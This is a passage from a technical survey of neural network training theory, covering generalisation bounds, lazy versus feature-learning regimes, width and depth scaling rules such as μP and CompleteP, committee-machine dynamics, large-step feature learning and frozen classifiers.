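Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, turn this distance into a bound on the error at new inputs. They fix the second layer at random signs, start the hidden weights small, and assume a sufficiently wide network. The bound applies to any loss that lies between 0 and 1, is zero for an exact prediction, and never changes by more than the prediction does. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on new data is at most

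√(2 yᵀH⁻¹y / n) + O(√(log(n/(λ_0 δ)) / n)),

with H at its infinite-width limit.

The hidden weights travel a total distance of approximately B = √(yᵀH⁻¹y). Arora and colleagues consider every network whose weights lie within B of initialisation, with no single neuron moving far, and measure how well the best of them can match n random signs. The average of this best correlation, the Rademacher complexity, is at most about B/√(2n). A standard theorem then limits the gap between training loss and expected loss to twice this number plus a small term, and the training loss is close to zero. The width does not appear in the bound because a wider network spreads the same total movement over more neurons. One can compute the main term from the data without training a network.

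The bound separates meaningful labels from random ones through the eigenvectors v_i of H, since

yᵀH⁻¹y = Σ_i (v_i · y)² / λ_i.

If the labels are independent random signs, each (v_i · y)² averages 1, so the sum averages Σ_i 1/λ_i. The eigenvalues of H average 1/2, so this average is at least 2n. When the sum is at least 2n, the main term of the bound is at least 2, which makes the bound vacuous for a loss that cannot exceed 1. The bound is small only when the labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. The error along those eigenvectors also decays fastest, which explains why networks take longer to fit random labels than true ones.

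Arora and colleagues tested both predictions on two classes of handwritten digits from MNIST and two classes of photographs from CIFAR, each with 10,000 training images. They trained the hidden layer of a network with 10,000 neurons and kept the output layer fixed. The true labels lay largely along the top eigenvectors, and the network fitted them quickly. Random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors and took longer to fit. As the researchers replaced a growing share of the true labels with random signs, the test error and the main term of the bound rose along very similar curves. The experiment supports yᵀH⁻¹y as a predictor of test error on these tasks, but it does not check the formal guarantee, because the network was far narrower than the theorems require.

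The bound also certifies certain functions as learnable. If yᵀH⁻¹y stays below a constant M however many examples one draws, about M/ε² examples are enough for an expected loss of ε. For a target b(β · x)^p, with p equal to 1 or any even number, Arora and colleagues prove that

√(yᵀH⁻¹y) ≤ 3p |b| ‖β‖^p.

The bounds for several such terms add up, so sums of them are learnable too. For a quadratic function xᵀAx, the square root is at most six times the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of A. For cos(β · x) − 1 it is at most 3‖β‖ sinh ‖β‖, which is about 3.5 when ‖β‖ = 1 and about 330,000 when ‖β‖ = 10. (The paper's own examples give such figures as bounds on yᵀH⁻¹y itself, but the theorem bounds its square root.)

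These limits look more favourable than they are because they don't include the dimension d. If x and β both have length one and d = 100, then β · x is typically about 0.1, and (β · x)⁴ is about 0.0001. Rescaling this target so that its values are of order one requires b = 10,000, which multiplies the number of examples needed for the guarantee by 10⁸.

### A similarity fixed before the labels

With a zero initial output, the prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights H⁻¹k(x) depend only on the inputs. For the third input in the example, the weights are 0.375 and −0.125, which give a prediction of 0.5 for labels (1, −1) and 0.25 for labels (1, 1). Changing the labels changes the coefficients c, and therefore how much each training input contributes to the learned function, but not K_hidden.

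Halverson objects that such training is not learning in the usual sense, since it only interpolates between training points with a function fixed in advance. K_hidden measures the similarity of two inputs only by the angle between them, so it treats every direction in the input space equally. If the label depends only on the first coordinate, two inputs that share this coordinate have the same label even when they differ in all the others. But if the two inputs are nearly perpendicular, their similarity is close to zero, and no number of labelled examples will raise it.

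## Rescaling the output: what decides whether training is lazy

In the proof of Du and colleagues, the hidden weights barely move because the network is very wide. Chizat and colleagues showed that multiplying the output by a large constant α also keeps the weights close to their starting values, for almost any model whose output is a differentiable function of its weights and starts near zero. The weights then need to move only a little to fit the labels, and over such a short distance the model is practically linear. The argument doesn't depend on the model having neurons or layers, and it applies whether or not the output layer is frozen.

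### Comparing two rates of change

Let w stand for all the trained weights together, f for the list of the n predictions on the training inputs, and y for the list of labels. Write Df for the table of first derivatives of the predictions with respect to the weights, and D²f for the second derivatives. The tangent kernel is built from Df, so training is lazy if the loss L falls a long way before Df changes much. A single gradient step of size η is enough to compare the two. It moves the weights a distance η‖∇L‖, which gives

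relative fall in the loss ≈ η ‖∇L‖² / L,

relative change in Df ≤ η ‖∇L‖ ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖.

Training starts out lazy if the fall in the loss is much the larger, that is, if ‖∇L‖/L is much greater than ‖D²f‖/‖Df‖. For the square loss the gradient has length of about ‖Df‖ ‖f − y‖, so ‖∇L‖/L is about 2‖Df‖/‖f − y‖. Chizat and colleagues drop the factor 2 and arrive at the condition

κ = ‖f − y‖ ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖² ≪ 1,

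with everything evaluated at the initial weights. (This κ is unrelated to the multiplier of the initial weights in the previous section.) Laziness is favoured by a short distance to the labels, a steep model and little curvature.

Replacing f by αf multiplies D²f by α and ‖Df‖² by α², so

κ = (1/α) ‖αf − y‖ ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖².

If the initial output is zero, κ falls in proportion to 1/α. Otherwise ‖αf − y‖ eventually grows in proportion to α, so κ levels off as α increases. A small κ is sufficient for laziness but not necessary.

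### A model with one weight

The model f(w) = α(w² − 1) has a single weight, which starts at w = 1, and a single training label of 1. Its output starts at zero, and it fits the label when w² = 1 + 1/α. The derivative of f is 2αw, so the tangent kernel is 4α²w², and training multiplies it by 1 + 1/α. The kernel therefore doubles when α = 1 but grows by only 1% when α = 100.

The linearised model is 2α(w − 1), and κ = 1/(2α). Gradient flow on the square loss has an exact solution for both models, which gives the following values.

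| α | κ | Final w | Final w, linearised | Growth of kernel | Largest gap between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.41421 | 1.50000 | 100% | 0.135 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.04881 | 1.05000 | 10% | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 1.00499 | 1.00500 | 1% | 0.0016 |

Each tenfold increase in α reduces the distance the weight travels and the gap between the outputs by a factor of about ten, and the gap between the two final weights by a factor of nearly a hundred.

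### What the theorems guarantee

Chizat and colleagues prove the same pattern for general models, provided that the initial output is zero and the first derivatives do not change too abruptly. They divide the loss by α², because multiplying the output by α would otherwise speed up training by a factor of α². Over any fixed training time, as α grows,

- the weights move a distance of order 1/α,
- the weights of the model and of its linearisation differ by order 1/α²,
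- their outputs differ by order 1/α.

In the proof, the weights move at a speed proportional to 1/α after the division by α², so they travel a distance of order 1/α in a fixed time. The tangent kernel changes by a similar proportion, so the two models' predictions change at rates that differ by order 1/α. Over a fixed time, this produces a gap of order 1/α between the predictions.

The constants in this theorem can grow exponentially with the training time. For the square loss, Chizat and colleagues give an explicit bound instead. The gap between the outputs, relative to the initial error, is at most K² times a version of κ, where K corresponds to the number of gradient steps. The ratio derived from a single step therefore also helps bound the gap over a longer run.

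A bound that holds for all time needs stronger assumptions. The loss must curve upwards at least as much as some parabola, as the square loss does. The gradients of the n predictions must also be linearly independent, which is the condition λ_min(H) > 0 from the convergence proof. Training then converges exponentially to a perfect fit, and the outputs never differ by more than order 1/α. With too few weights for such a fit, a large α still gives exponential convergence, but possibly only to a local minimum, since lazy training does not reach better weights that may exist further away.

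These theorems assume a smooth model, so they do not strictly cover ReLU networks, whose kinks require the kind of counting argument that Du and colleagues used.

### Making the initial output zero

Rescaling also enlarges the initial network's random output. At α = 100, this output typically has a magnitude of about 70, while the labels are ±1, so training would mostly consist of removing it.

Chizat and colleagues avoid this in two ways. For two-layer networks they use symmetrised initialisation, the pairing of opposite neurons described in the previous section, which makes the output zero for every α. For deeper networks they subtract the initial output and train

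α (f(w) − f(w(0))),

where w(0) denotes the initial weights. The subtracted term is constant, so the gradients and the tangent kernel are those of αf. This works for any architecture, but one has to keep a copy of the initial network and evaluate it on every input. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, checked what happens without the subtraction. For α of order one or smaller it made no difference, but for α much larger than one, training failed to converge.

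### Large initial weights act like a large α

Many networks have no explicit α, but the size of their initial weights can take its place. If multiplying all the trained weights by λ multiplies the output by λ^q, then starting from weights λ times larger has the same effect on κ as multiplying the output by λ^q. For a two-layer ReLU network, q is 2 if both layers train and 1 if the output layer is frozen.

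Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out how this choice affects the learned function in a model simple enough to solve. In its two-layer form the model is

f(x) = Σ_i (u_i² − v_i²) x_i,

where all the u_i and v_i start at the same value τ, so that the initial output is zero. The function is linear in x, with coefficients β_i = u_i² − v_i². If there are fewer examples than coefficients, many choices of β fit the data. Under the square loss, gradient flow from a very large τ selects the β with the smallest sum of squares, which is the kernel solution. From a very small τ it selects the β with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to have many zeros.

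When the only training example is x = (1, ½) with y = 1, the large start gives β = (0.8, 0.4) and the small start gives β = (1, 0). Both fit the example perfectly, but only the second solution ignores the second coordinate. Intermediate values of τ give intermediate solutions, so the change from lazy to rich is gradual.

### Why width has the same effect

In a two-layer network the factor in front of the sum depends on the width. Write it as m^(−s):

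f(x) = m^(−s) Σ_r a_r σ(w_r · x).

If each hidden response shifts by δ in the direction that helps, the output changes by m^(−s) × m × δ = m^(1−s) δ. For a change of order one, each hidden weight vector therefore has to move by about

δ = m^(s−1).

With m = 10,000, this is 0.01 for s = ½ and 1 for s = 1. For inputs of length one, the initial inner products w_r · x are of order one, so shifting them by 0.01 switches few neurons on or off, while shifting them by 1 switches many.

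Chizat and colleagues reach the same rule through κ. They show that, for smooth activations and neurons whose initial outputs average to zero, κ is on average at most of order m^(−1/2) + m^(s−1). The term m^(−1/2) comes from the initial output, which has size about m^(1/2−s) and which training also has to cancel. Both terms vanish as m grows when s is below 1, so every such network becomes lazy if it is wide enough. This includes networks with the customary 1/√m scaling, where s = 1/2.

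In the earlier example of two inputs at 60 degrees, with 10,000 neurons and the factor 1/√m, a neuron active on both inputs moved by 0.03. With the factor 1/m, which is mean-field scaling (s = 1), the neuron would have to move by 3 in the linearised model. Over that distance many activations change, so the linearised model no longer describes the network.

The name "mean-field" comes from physics. With the factor 1/m, the output is an average over neurons, and at large width it depends only on how the pairs (w_r, a_r) are distributed. Each neuron's updates depend on the prediction errors, which are determined by all the neurons together and hardly at all by any single one. One can therefore replace the m separate equations with a single partial differential equation for the distribution. Each neuron's gradient also has a factor 1/m, so the learning rate must grow in proportion to m to keep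 training from slowing down.

### Extending mean-field scaling to deep networks

Every layer in a deep network has its own scale, and dividing the output by m does not determine the scales of the other layers. Pehlevan and Bordelon (2023), in *Lecture Notes on Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Networks*, derive the right scales from three requirements: the hidden responses start at order one, the predictions change at a rate of order one, and the hidden responses also change at a rate of order one.

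A network with a factor 1/√m at each layer after the first meets the requirement on the initial responses. Dividing its output by a further constant γ makes the tangent kernel γ² times smaller, so the learning rate must be γ² times larger to keep the predictions changing at the same rate. The weights then move γ² × 1/γ = γ times as fast, and the hidden responses move at a rate of order γ/√m instead of 1/√m. This rate is of order one only if γ is proportional to √m. Any slower growth of γ leads to kernel behaviour at infinite width. For one hidden layer, dividing by γ = √m turns the original factor 1/√m into the mean-field factor 1/m.

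Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, had already classified a large family of such choices. They scale each layer's multiplier and initial weights, and the overall learning rate, by powers of the width. Some combinations make the network's values grow without bound, and others leave its output unchanged throughout training. They prove that every remaining combination has an infinite-width limit that either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but never both. They also show that the initial output is zero in any limit that learns features, so wide networks of this kind don't need their initial output subtracted.

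The default initialisation in common software, used with one learning rate for every layer, puts training in the kernel regime. The output weights start at a size of about 1/√m. One step changes each output weight in proportion to its neuron's response, and together the m changes shift the output by about m times the learning rate. The rate must therefore be at most of order 1/m to keep the output from blowing up, and at that rate the hidden responses move by only about 1/√m.

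Yang and Hu's remedy is the maximal-update parametrisation, or μP. The output weights start at about 1/m. For ordinary gradient descent, the output layer's learning rate is m times smaller than that of the middle layers, and the first layer's is m times larger. Every layer then changes as much as it can without making training unstable, which is why the scheme is called "maximal". With one hidden layer, μP is equivalent to mean-field scaling.

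The proof of the dichotomy assumes a non-linear activation, and Yang and Hu give an exception that involves a frozen output layer. If σ(z) = z and only the hidden layer trains, the network is linear in its trained weights w_r, so the tangent kernel is constant at every scale. Yet under mean-field scaling the hidden responses still move by order one. Freezing the output layer keeps the kernel constant here only because the activation is linear.

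### Networks learning from a three-neuron teacher

Chizat and colleagues tested the effect of scale using a task whose useful features are known. A "teacher" network with three ReLU neurons generates the labels, and a wider "student" network learns from them. Both of the student's layers are trained, starting from Gaussian weights with variance τ², so doubling τ is equivalent to multiplying the output by four.

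In two dimensions, with 15 examples and 20 student neurons, one can plot every weight vector. The vectors turned towards the teacher's three directions when τ was small and hardly moved when it was large, but the training loss was close to zero in both cases. In Simon and colleagues' version, which uses mean-field scaling, output multipliers of only 0.1 and 30 produced the two behaviours.

Lazy training generalised worse in 100 dimensions. With 1,000 examples and 50 student neurons in symmetrised pairs, the test loss rose with τ until it levelled off at the test loss of the linearised model. Because stopping early can improve kernel methods, Chizat and colleagues also recorded the lowest test loss at any point in training, to check that the poor results did not come from training for too long.

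Another test varied the width instead of τ. With the factor 1/√m, the test loss rose as the student grew wider, while with 1/m it stayed close to zero. A third test gave the student fresh random examples throughout training, so that data was no longer limited. A student with a large τ still ended at a clearly positive loss, as one would expect if lazy training had stopped at a local minimum. A small τ gave good results, and over a range of intermediate values the loss was still falling slowly when the run ended.

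These experiments show that scale alone can determine whether a student finds the teacher's directions. They are weaker evidence of how much scale matters in other settings, because a target made of three neurons is about as favourable to feature learning as a target can be.

### Where the crossover lies

If a network's output already has the factor 1/√m, multiplying it by α makes the total factor α/√m. By the width rule, each hidden response then has to shift by about 1/(α√m). The boundary between lazy training and feature learning should therefore lie near α√m = 1, or α = 0.01 for 10,000 neurons.

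Geiger and colleagues tested this with fully connected networks of three hidden layers on 10,000 images of clothing sorted into two classes. The networks used a smoothed ReLU, and α ranged over 11 orders of magnitude. Curves of test error against α differed between widths, but after a vertical rescaling they coincided when plotted against α√m. The change in the tangent kernel also depended on α√m. In the lazy regime the relative change was proportional to 1/(α√m), and it reached 100% at about the crossover.

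There is a simple explanation in terms of time. With the loss divided by α², the hidden responses move at a rate of about 1/(α√m), so they need a time of about

t_1 = α√m

to change by order one. Lazy training needs a time of order one to fit the data, whatever α and m are. If α√m is 100, training ends when the responses have completed about 1% of that change. If α√m is 0.01, the responses have changed completely by time 0.01, but the small α has kept the output far below the labels. The weights then grow rapidly and the loss drops sharply. Geiger and colleagues observed both the sudden drop and the predicted dependence of its timing on α√m.

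The growth of the weights also enlarges the kernel. In a network with k hidden layers, multiplying all k + 1 layers of weights by λ multiplies the output by λ^(k+1) and the kernel by λ^(2k). The output has to grow by a factor of about 1/(α√m), so the kernel should grow by that factor raised to the power 2k/(k + 1), which is 1.5 for three hidden layers. The measured power was about 1.3, which is reasonable agreement given the assumption that every layer grows by the same factor.

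Widening a network at a fixed α therefore makes it gradually lazier. Unless α shrinks as 1/√m, a comparison of widths can mix the benefit of more neurons with the effect of changing regime. In these experiments, which regime predicted better depended on the architecture and the data, so α√m alone does not determine it.

### Why cross-entropy ends laziness

With the square loss, the weights can stop moving once the output matches the targets. With cross-entropy, a larger output always lowers the loss on a correctly classified example. The output has to grow to about ln(1/ε) to reach a loss of ε, so the weights keep moving for as long as training continues. For losses of this kind, the theorem of Chizat and colleagues guarantees laziness only over a fixed time.

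In the one-weight model, suppose that the label is +1 and the loss is e^(−f), which behaves like cross-entropy when the loss is small. A loss of ε requires

w² = 1 + ln(1/ε)/α.

With α = 100, the kernel has grown by 4.6% when the loss reaches 0.01. It doubles only when the loss reaches e^(−100), or about 4 × 10^(−44). The loss falls roughly as 1/t, so doubling would take about 10^43 units of time. With the square loss, the same model comes within 1% of its target in little more than one unit.

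*Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) locates this boundary for the diagonal model of Woodworth and colleagues. With k layers and initial weights of size τ, training leaves the kernel regime when the loss falls to about e^(−cτ^k), for some constant c. The result therefore depends on the order in which the limits are taken. Unlimited training at a fixed τ ends with the bias of the rich regime, however large τ is, while letting τ grow at a fixed training time gives the kernel solution.

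In simulations, Moroshko and colleagues found that some of the limiting behaviour appeared only at losses far below 10^(−100). At ordinary losses and moderate initial scales, even small problems ended up between the kernel solution and the rich one. So although training with cross-entropy eventually stops being lazy in principle, a classifier with a large enough scale can remain lazy throughout any practical training run.

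Geiger and colleagues avoided the difficulty by using a loss that let them stop training once every training example was classified correctly by a fixed margin. Ji and Telgarsky deal with it in their convergence theorem by fixing the target error ε in advance.

### Lazy layers in deep transformers

Depth raises the same question of scale. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, pass a vector h through a long sequence of blocks, and each block adds its own output to h. To keep the sum under control, one can multiply each contribution by a power of the number of blocks B:

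h ← h + B^(−p) F(h),

where F is the function that the block computes. At the start of training the contributions are nearly random and add up to about B^(1/2−p), so p must be at least ½. Once training begins, the changes in the contributions reinforce each other, so each block should change h by about 1/B. If the weights inside a block move by δ, this requires B^(−p) δ = 1/B, or

δ = B^(p−1).

This is the width rule again, with B in place of m and p in place of s.

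*Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows what this implies using a block that multiplies h by two weights in succession. When both weights change, the block's output contains terms proportional to δ, which its linearisation reproduces, and a term proportional to δ², which the linearisation omits. The ratio of the omitted term to the others is about B^(p−1). For p = ½ this ratio is 10% at 100 blocks and tends to zero as the network gets deeper, while for p = 1 it stays constant. A very deep network with p = ½ can therefore change its internal vector h by order one, and so learn features by the usual test, while every block remains lazy with respect to its own weights.

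Dey and colleagues call the p = 1 scheme CompleteP. They combine it with μP for the width and adjust several other training settings to match. In language models of 2 to 128 layers, it was the only scheme tested whose best learning rate stayed the same as depth increased. In models with about 1.5 billion parameters outside the embedding layers, it reached the same loss as μP alone with 11.8% less computation at the best ratio of width to depth, and with 34.4% less at 179 layers. The version with p = ½ did worse than μP alone in both cases.

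These gains may have causes other than laziness. Without a correction for depth, μP also becomes unstable or badly tuned in deep networks, which is a separate problem. The comparison between p = ½ and p = 1 is more relevant, but Dey and colleagues tuned the learning rate on two-layer models and reused it for deeper ones, so a poor learning rate may explain part of the disadvantage of p = ½. They present the argument about lazy blocks as a heuristic.

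*Feature Learning in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2023) favoured p = ½ and reported that, for blocks with a single layer, the best settings carried over from shallow to deep networks. The calculation above is consistent with that result, because a block with one layer of weights has no δ² term to lose. Simon and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it was still unclear which of the two limits is more important to study.

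## Frozen output layers that still learn features

The width rule in the previous section depends on the factor in front of the sum over neurons, not on whether the output weights are trained. A network with a fixed output layer should therefore learn features whenever its hidden weights have to move far to fit the data. Physicists worked out such a case in detail more than twenty years before the theory of lazy training.

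### Committee machines

A soft committee machine is a two-layer network whose output weights all stay at 1:

f(x) = Σ_r σ(w_r · x).

In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla (1995) trained a student of this kind with m neurons on labels from a teacher of the same kind with k neurons. The teacher's weight vectors u_1, …, u_k are perpendicular and have length one. The activation is σ(z) = erf(z/√2), an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Each training step uses a fresh random input and a step size of η/d. The sum has no factor 1/√m and m can be as small as 3, so the student cannot match the teacher unless its hidden responses change by order one.

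The student has md weights, but its error depends on far fewer numbers. When d is large, the values w_r · x and u_j · x are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are the overlaps

Q_rs = w_r · w_s and R_rj = w_r · u_j.

Physicists call such quantities order parameters. Half the mean squared error on new inputs is

E = (1/π) { Σ_rs arcsin[Q_rs / √((1 + Q_rr)(1 + Q_ss))] + kπ/6 − 2 Σ_rj arcsin[R_rj / √(2(1 + Q_rr))] }.

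If t is the number of examples divided by d, the overlaps obey

dR_rj/dt = η ⟨e_r (u_j · x)⟩,

dQ_rs/dt = η ⟨e_r (w_s · x)⟩ + η ⟨e_s (w_r · x)⟩ + η² ⟨e_r e_s⟩,

where e_r = σ′(w_r · x)(y − f(x)) is the error signal at neuron r and the brackets denote an average over inputs. With three neurons in each network there are 15 equations, however large d is. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, later proved that for smooth, bounded activations the true overlaps stay within order 1/√d of this solution over any fixed time t.

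### The plateau and the breaking of symmetry

The student's vectors start almost perpendicular to the teacher's. With m = k and a small η, they soon reach a symmetric state in which every student neuron has the same overlap with every teacher neuron:

Q_rs = 1/(2m − 1), R_rj = 1/√(m(2m − 1)).

For m = 3 these values are 0.20 and 0.26. Each student vector then points along u_1 + u_2 + u_3, and its cosine with each teacher vector is 0.58. The error is 0.020, compared with 0.5 for a network that always outputs zero. So the hidden weights already point in a relevant direction, but the three neurons are copies of one another, and the error stops falling.

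This plateau is unstable. If one student neuron has a slightly larger overlap with one teacher neuron than with the others, that overlap grows and the others shrink. Saad and Solla show that the difference grows exponentially, with a time constant of

(π/2m) √(2m − 1) (2m + 1)^(3/2)

in units of 1/η, which is about 22 for m = 3. At η = 0.1, growth by a factor of e therefore takes about 220d examples. Their simulations started from overlaps of at most 10⁻¹², so the plateau lasted for more than 5,000d examples. Random initial weights in practice give overlaps of about 1/√d. That start is far less symmetric, so the plateau is much shorter.

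After the symmetry breaks, each student neuron specialises in one teacher neuron. Its overlap with that neuron tends to 1 and its other overlaps tend to 0. The error then decays exponentially to zero if η is below about √3π/m. A student with fewer neurons than its teacher goes through similar stages, but its error levels off at a positive value proportional to k − m.

Whether neurons specialise can also depend on the amount of data. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (1998) treats a finite training set and studies the weights in statistical equilibrium instead of following their path during training. Below a critical number of examples per weight, the student's neurons remain interchangeable. Above that number, specialisation sets in continuously if there are two neurons, growing at first as the square root of the excess over the critical number. With three or more neurons, it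 appears in a sudden jump.

*An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network* (Tian, 2017) analyses the same architecture with ReLU neurons. Suppose each student vector starts with a component p along its own teacher vector and a component q along each of the other teacher vectors. Gradient flow on the expected loss converges to the teacher if p is greater than q, however small the gap, and to a saddle point if they are equal. Setting these starting values requires knowing the teacher, so the theorem explains the symmetry breaking but does not provide a practical initialisation.

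Tian's simulations also show that freezing the output weights can prevent the student from recovering the teacher. The student succeeded when the fixed weights were all positive but failed when they had mixed signs, even if they were the teacher's own output weights. Goldt and colleagues found that ReLU students need not specialise one to one even when every output weight is 1. With five student neurons and two teacher neurons, every student neuron kept some overlap with the teacher's neurons. Learning the relevant directions is therefore easier than recovering each teacher neuron.

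### One large gradient step

*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) studies a wide network after a single step of gradient descent, whereas committee machines have few neurons and train for a long time. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels follow a single-index target, y = g(u · x) plus noise. The width m, the input dimension d and the number of examples n all grow in proportion. The hidden weight vectors start with a length of about one. The network's output has the usual factor 1/√m, and the output weights also have a typical size of 1/√m, so each neuron contributes about 1/m to the output, as in mean-field scaling.

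The output weights stay fixed during the step that updates the hidden weights. Ba and colleagues then refit the output weights on n fresh examples by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. This refit measures how good the new features are and does not use the frozen output weights.

The initial output is close to zero, so the error on example i is approximately y_i. Gradient descent moves w_r in the direction

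(a_r/√m) (1/n) Σ_i y_i σ′(w_r · x_i) x_i.

Now replace σ′ by its average μ = E[σ′(z)], where z is a standard Gaussian variable. With a step size of η√m, neuron r moves by

η μ a_r v, where v = (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i.

The vector v is the same for every neuron, and only the coefficient a_r differs. The change in the whole matrix of hidden weights is thus the product of one column and one row, which is a matrix of rank one. The vector v also points towards the target direction. Inputs perpendicular to u are unrelated to the label and average out, which leaves

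E[v] = c u, with c = E[g′(z)].

With n examples, v contains noise of length about √(d E[y²]/n). For the linear target g(z) = z with no label noise and n = 10d, the cosine between v and u is still about 0.95.

Replacing σ′ by its average leaves out a remainder, which for a single neuron can be as large as the shared part. But the remainders of different neurons point in different directions, so they do not accumulate. Ba and colleagues prove that the remainder matrix has a smaller operator norm (the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector) than the full gradient, by a factor of about √n, up to logarithms.

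If μ and c are of order one, this update gives neuron r a component of about η/√m along u, so its effect depends on the step size η.

With a small step, where η stays constant as m grows, the gain is about 1/√m. That is no more than the overlap of about 1/√d that each neuron had with u by chance. The gains are coordinated, however, and Ba and colleagues prove that for an odd activation they always improve on the initial random features, as long as μ and c are not zero. The improvement vanishes when m is much larger than d. It also has a ceiling, because for ridge regression the trained features are equivalent to noisy linear ones,

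μ (w_r · x) + independent noise.

A weighted sum of these features can fit only the linear part of g, so the error is at least the variance of the non-linear part, and the network cannot beat the best linear model. When n grows in proportion to d, the same lower bound holds for random features, the initial tangent kernel and a wide class of kernels that depend only on the angle or distance between inputs.

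With a large step, where η grows as √m, each neuron gains a component of order one along u. Its response becomes approximately σ(b u · x + ξ), where b depends on a_r, and ξ comes from the initial weights and acts like random noise. Averaging many neurons with similar b removes ξ and leaves a function of u · x alone. The quality of the fit depends on the smallest mismatch between that function and the target,

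D = min over b of E[(g(z) − E_ξ σ(bz + ξ))²],

with z and ξ standard Gaussian. For a bounded activation and a large enough ratio n/d, Ba and colleagues prove that the error is at most 10D plus terms that vanish as n/d grows. If σ and g are both the error function erf, b = √3 makes D exactly zero, and the error falls in proportion to d/n. For this target the floor for the fixed kernels is about 0.040, or 9% of the target's variance.

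One large step is not always enough. The guarantee is useful only for pairs of σ and g with a small D. The step also requires c to be non-zero. For g(z) = z² − 1, c is zero, so v contains no information about u.

Feature learning depends on the network's scaling as well as the step size. In a simulation by Ba and colleagues with 512 input dimensions and a target made of two ReLU neurons, the hidden vectors turned towards the target's directions under mean-field scaling. When the additional factor 1/√m was removed, the vectors stayed near their starting points, although the training loss still became small.

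### Several large steps

A rank-one update can add only one direction. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2024) considers targets that depend on several directions u_1, …, u_k. It proves that a batch of order d examples is necessary and sufficient for one large step to find a direction, but that with this batch size the step finds only one. To learn several directions in one step, the network needs a batch of at least order d², and more for some targets.

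Further steps help if each uses a fresh batch and the output layer stays fixed. Take the target

y = u_1 · x + (u_1 · x)(u_2 · x).

In the first step, the network learns u_1, the direction of the linear term. A ReLU neuron that has turned towards u_1 is active mainly where u_1 · x is positive, and there the product term rises with u_2 · x. The next gradient therefore has a component along u_2. Dandi and colleagues call this the staircase property. A network can learn a new direction if the target is linear in it when the directions already learned are held constant.

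The target u_1 · x + (u_2 · x)(u_3 · x) has no such staircase. Knowing u_1 · x gives no information about the product, which is uncorrelated with both u_2 · x and u_3 · x. With batches of order d, training does not find u_2 or u_3 in any fixed number of steps.

The difference appears even after one step, when Dandi and colleagues refitted the output layer and compared the result with random features. The error fell sharply for the first target, because features that depend on u_1 · x make the product term linear in what remains. The step brought no improvement for the second target.

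### Steps too large for the linearised model

In the linearised model, each gradient descent step of size η multiplies the error along an eigenvector of the Gram matrix by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. If η is above 2/λ, the error therefore grows without limit. A real network can still converge at such a step size, because the growing error changes the tangent kernel. Lewkowycz and colleagues described this in 2020 and named it the catapult effect.

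The smallest example is a network with σ(z) = z, a single input x = 1 and a label of 0. If both layers train, the output and tangent kernel are

f = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r w_r and K = (1/m) Σ_r (a_r² + w_r²),

and one step changes them to

f (1 − ηK + η²f²/m) and K − (ηf²/m)(4 − ηK).

If ηK lies between 2 and 4, the output grows at first. Once f² is comparable to m, the kernel falls by order one, and it keeps falling until ηK is below 2 and the output can shrink. For m = 10,000 and initial values K = 2 and f = 1, a step size of 1.5 makes the output grow to a magnitude of 57 in seven steps and then shrink to zero, with K ending at about 0.15. With a step size of 0.5, K changes by less than 0.001, so increasing the step size alone is enough to take this wide network out of the lazy regime.

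Freezing the output layer removes the effect from this example. K is then the average of a_r², which never changes, so every step multiplies the output by the same factor. Any step size above 2/K therefore makes training diverge. The calculation does not cover non-linear activations, where large steps can still change the kernel by switching neurons on and off.

### Image networks with a frozen classifier

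The last layer of an image network, the classifier, holds one weight vector for each class. The network scores each class by taking the inner product of its vector with the last hidden vector h and adding a small constant for that class, then chooses the class with the highest score. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018), in *Fix your classifier*, replaced the trained class vectors with fixed, random, perpendicular vectors of length one. They also rescaled h to length one and trained a single number α that multiplies all the inner products.

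| Network | Dataset | Trained classifier | Frozen classifier | Share of weights frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 93.03% | 93.14% | 0.07% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 77.73% | 77.67% | 4.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.3% | 75.3% | 8.0% |
| DenseNet-169 | ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.0% | 11.8% |
| ShuffleNet | ImageNet | 65.9% | 65.4% | 52.6% |

The middle columns give accuracy on validation images. The figures for trained classifiers come from earlier publications, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. On CIFAR-10, training error was clearly higher with the frozen classifier, although validation accuracy was the same.

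These networks have to learn features as long as α, which acts as the output scale, is moderate. ResNet-50's last hidden vector h has 2,048 dimensions, so at the start its cosine with the correct class vector is typically about 0.02. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, α must be 9.1 to give the correct class a probability of 0.9, even if h points exactly along that class's vector. With α near 10, h must therefore turn almost all the way towards its class vector. With α = 1,000, an extra cosine of 0.01 would be enough, and the hidden layers would hardly have to change. Hoffer and colleagues observed that the trained α grew only logarithmically, and on CIFAR-10 a constant α of 1 or 10 gave similar accuracy.

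A later discovery suggested a better choice of frozen vectors. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that if training continues after the training error reaches zero, the last hidden vectors of each class converge to a single point. The class means and the classifier's vectors both approach a simplex, an arrangement in which all vectors have the same length and the angle between every pair is the same and as large as possible. For C classes, the cosine of this angle is −1/(C − 1), so the angle is 120 degrees for three classes and about 90.06 degrees for 1,000.

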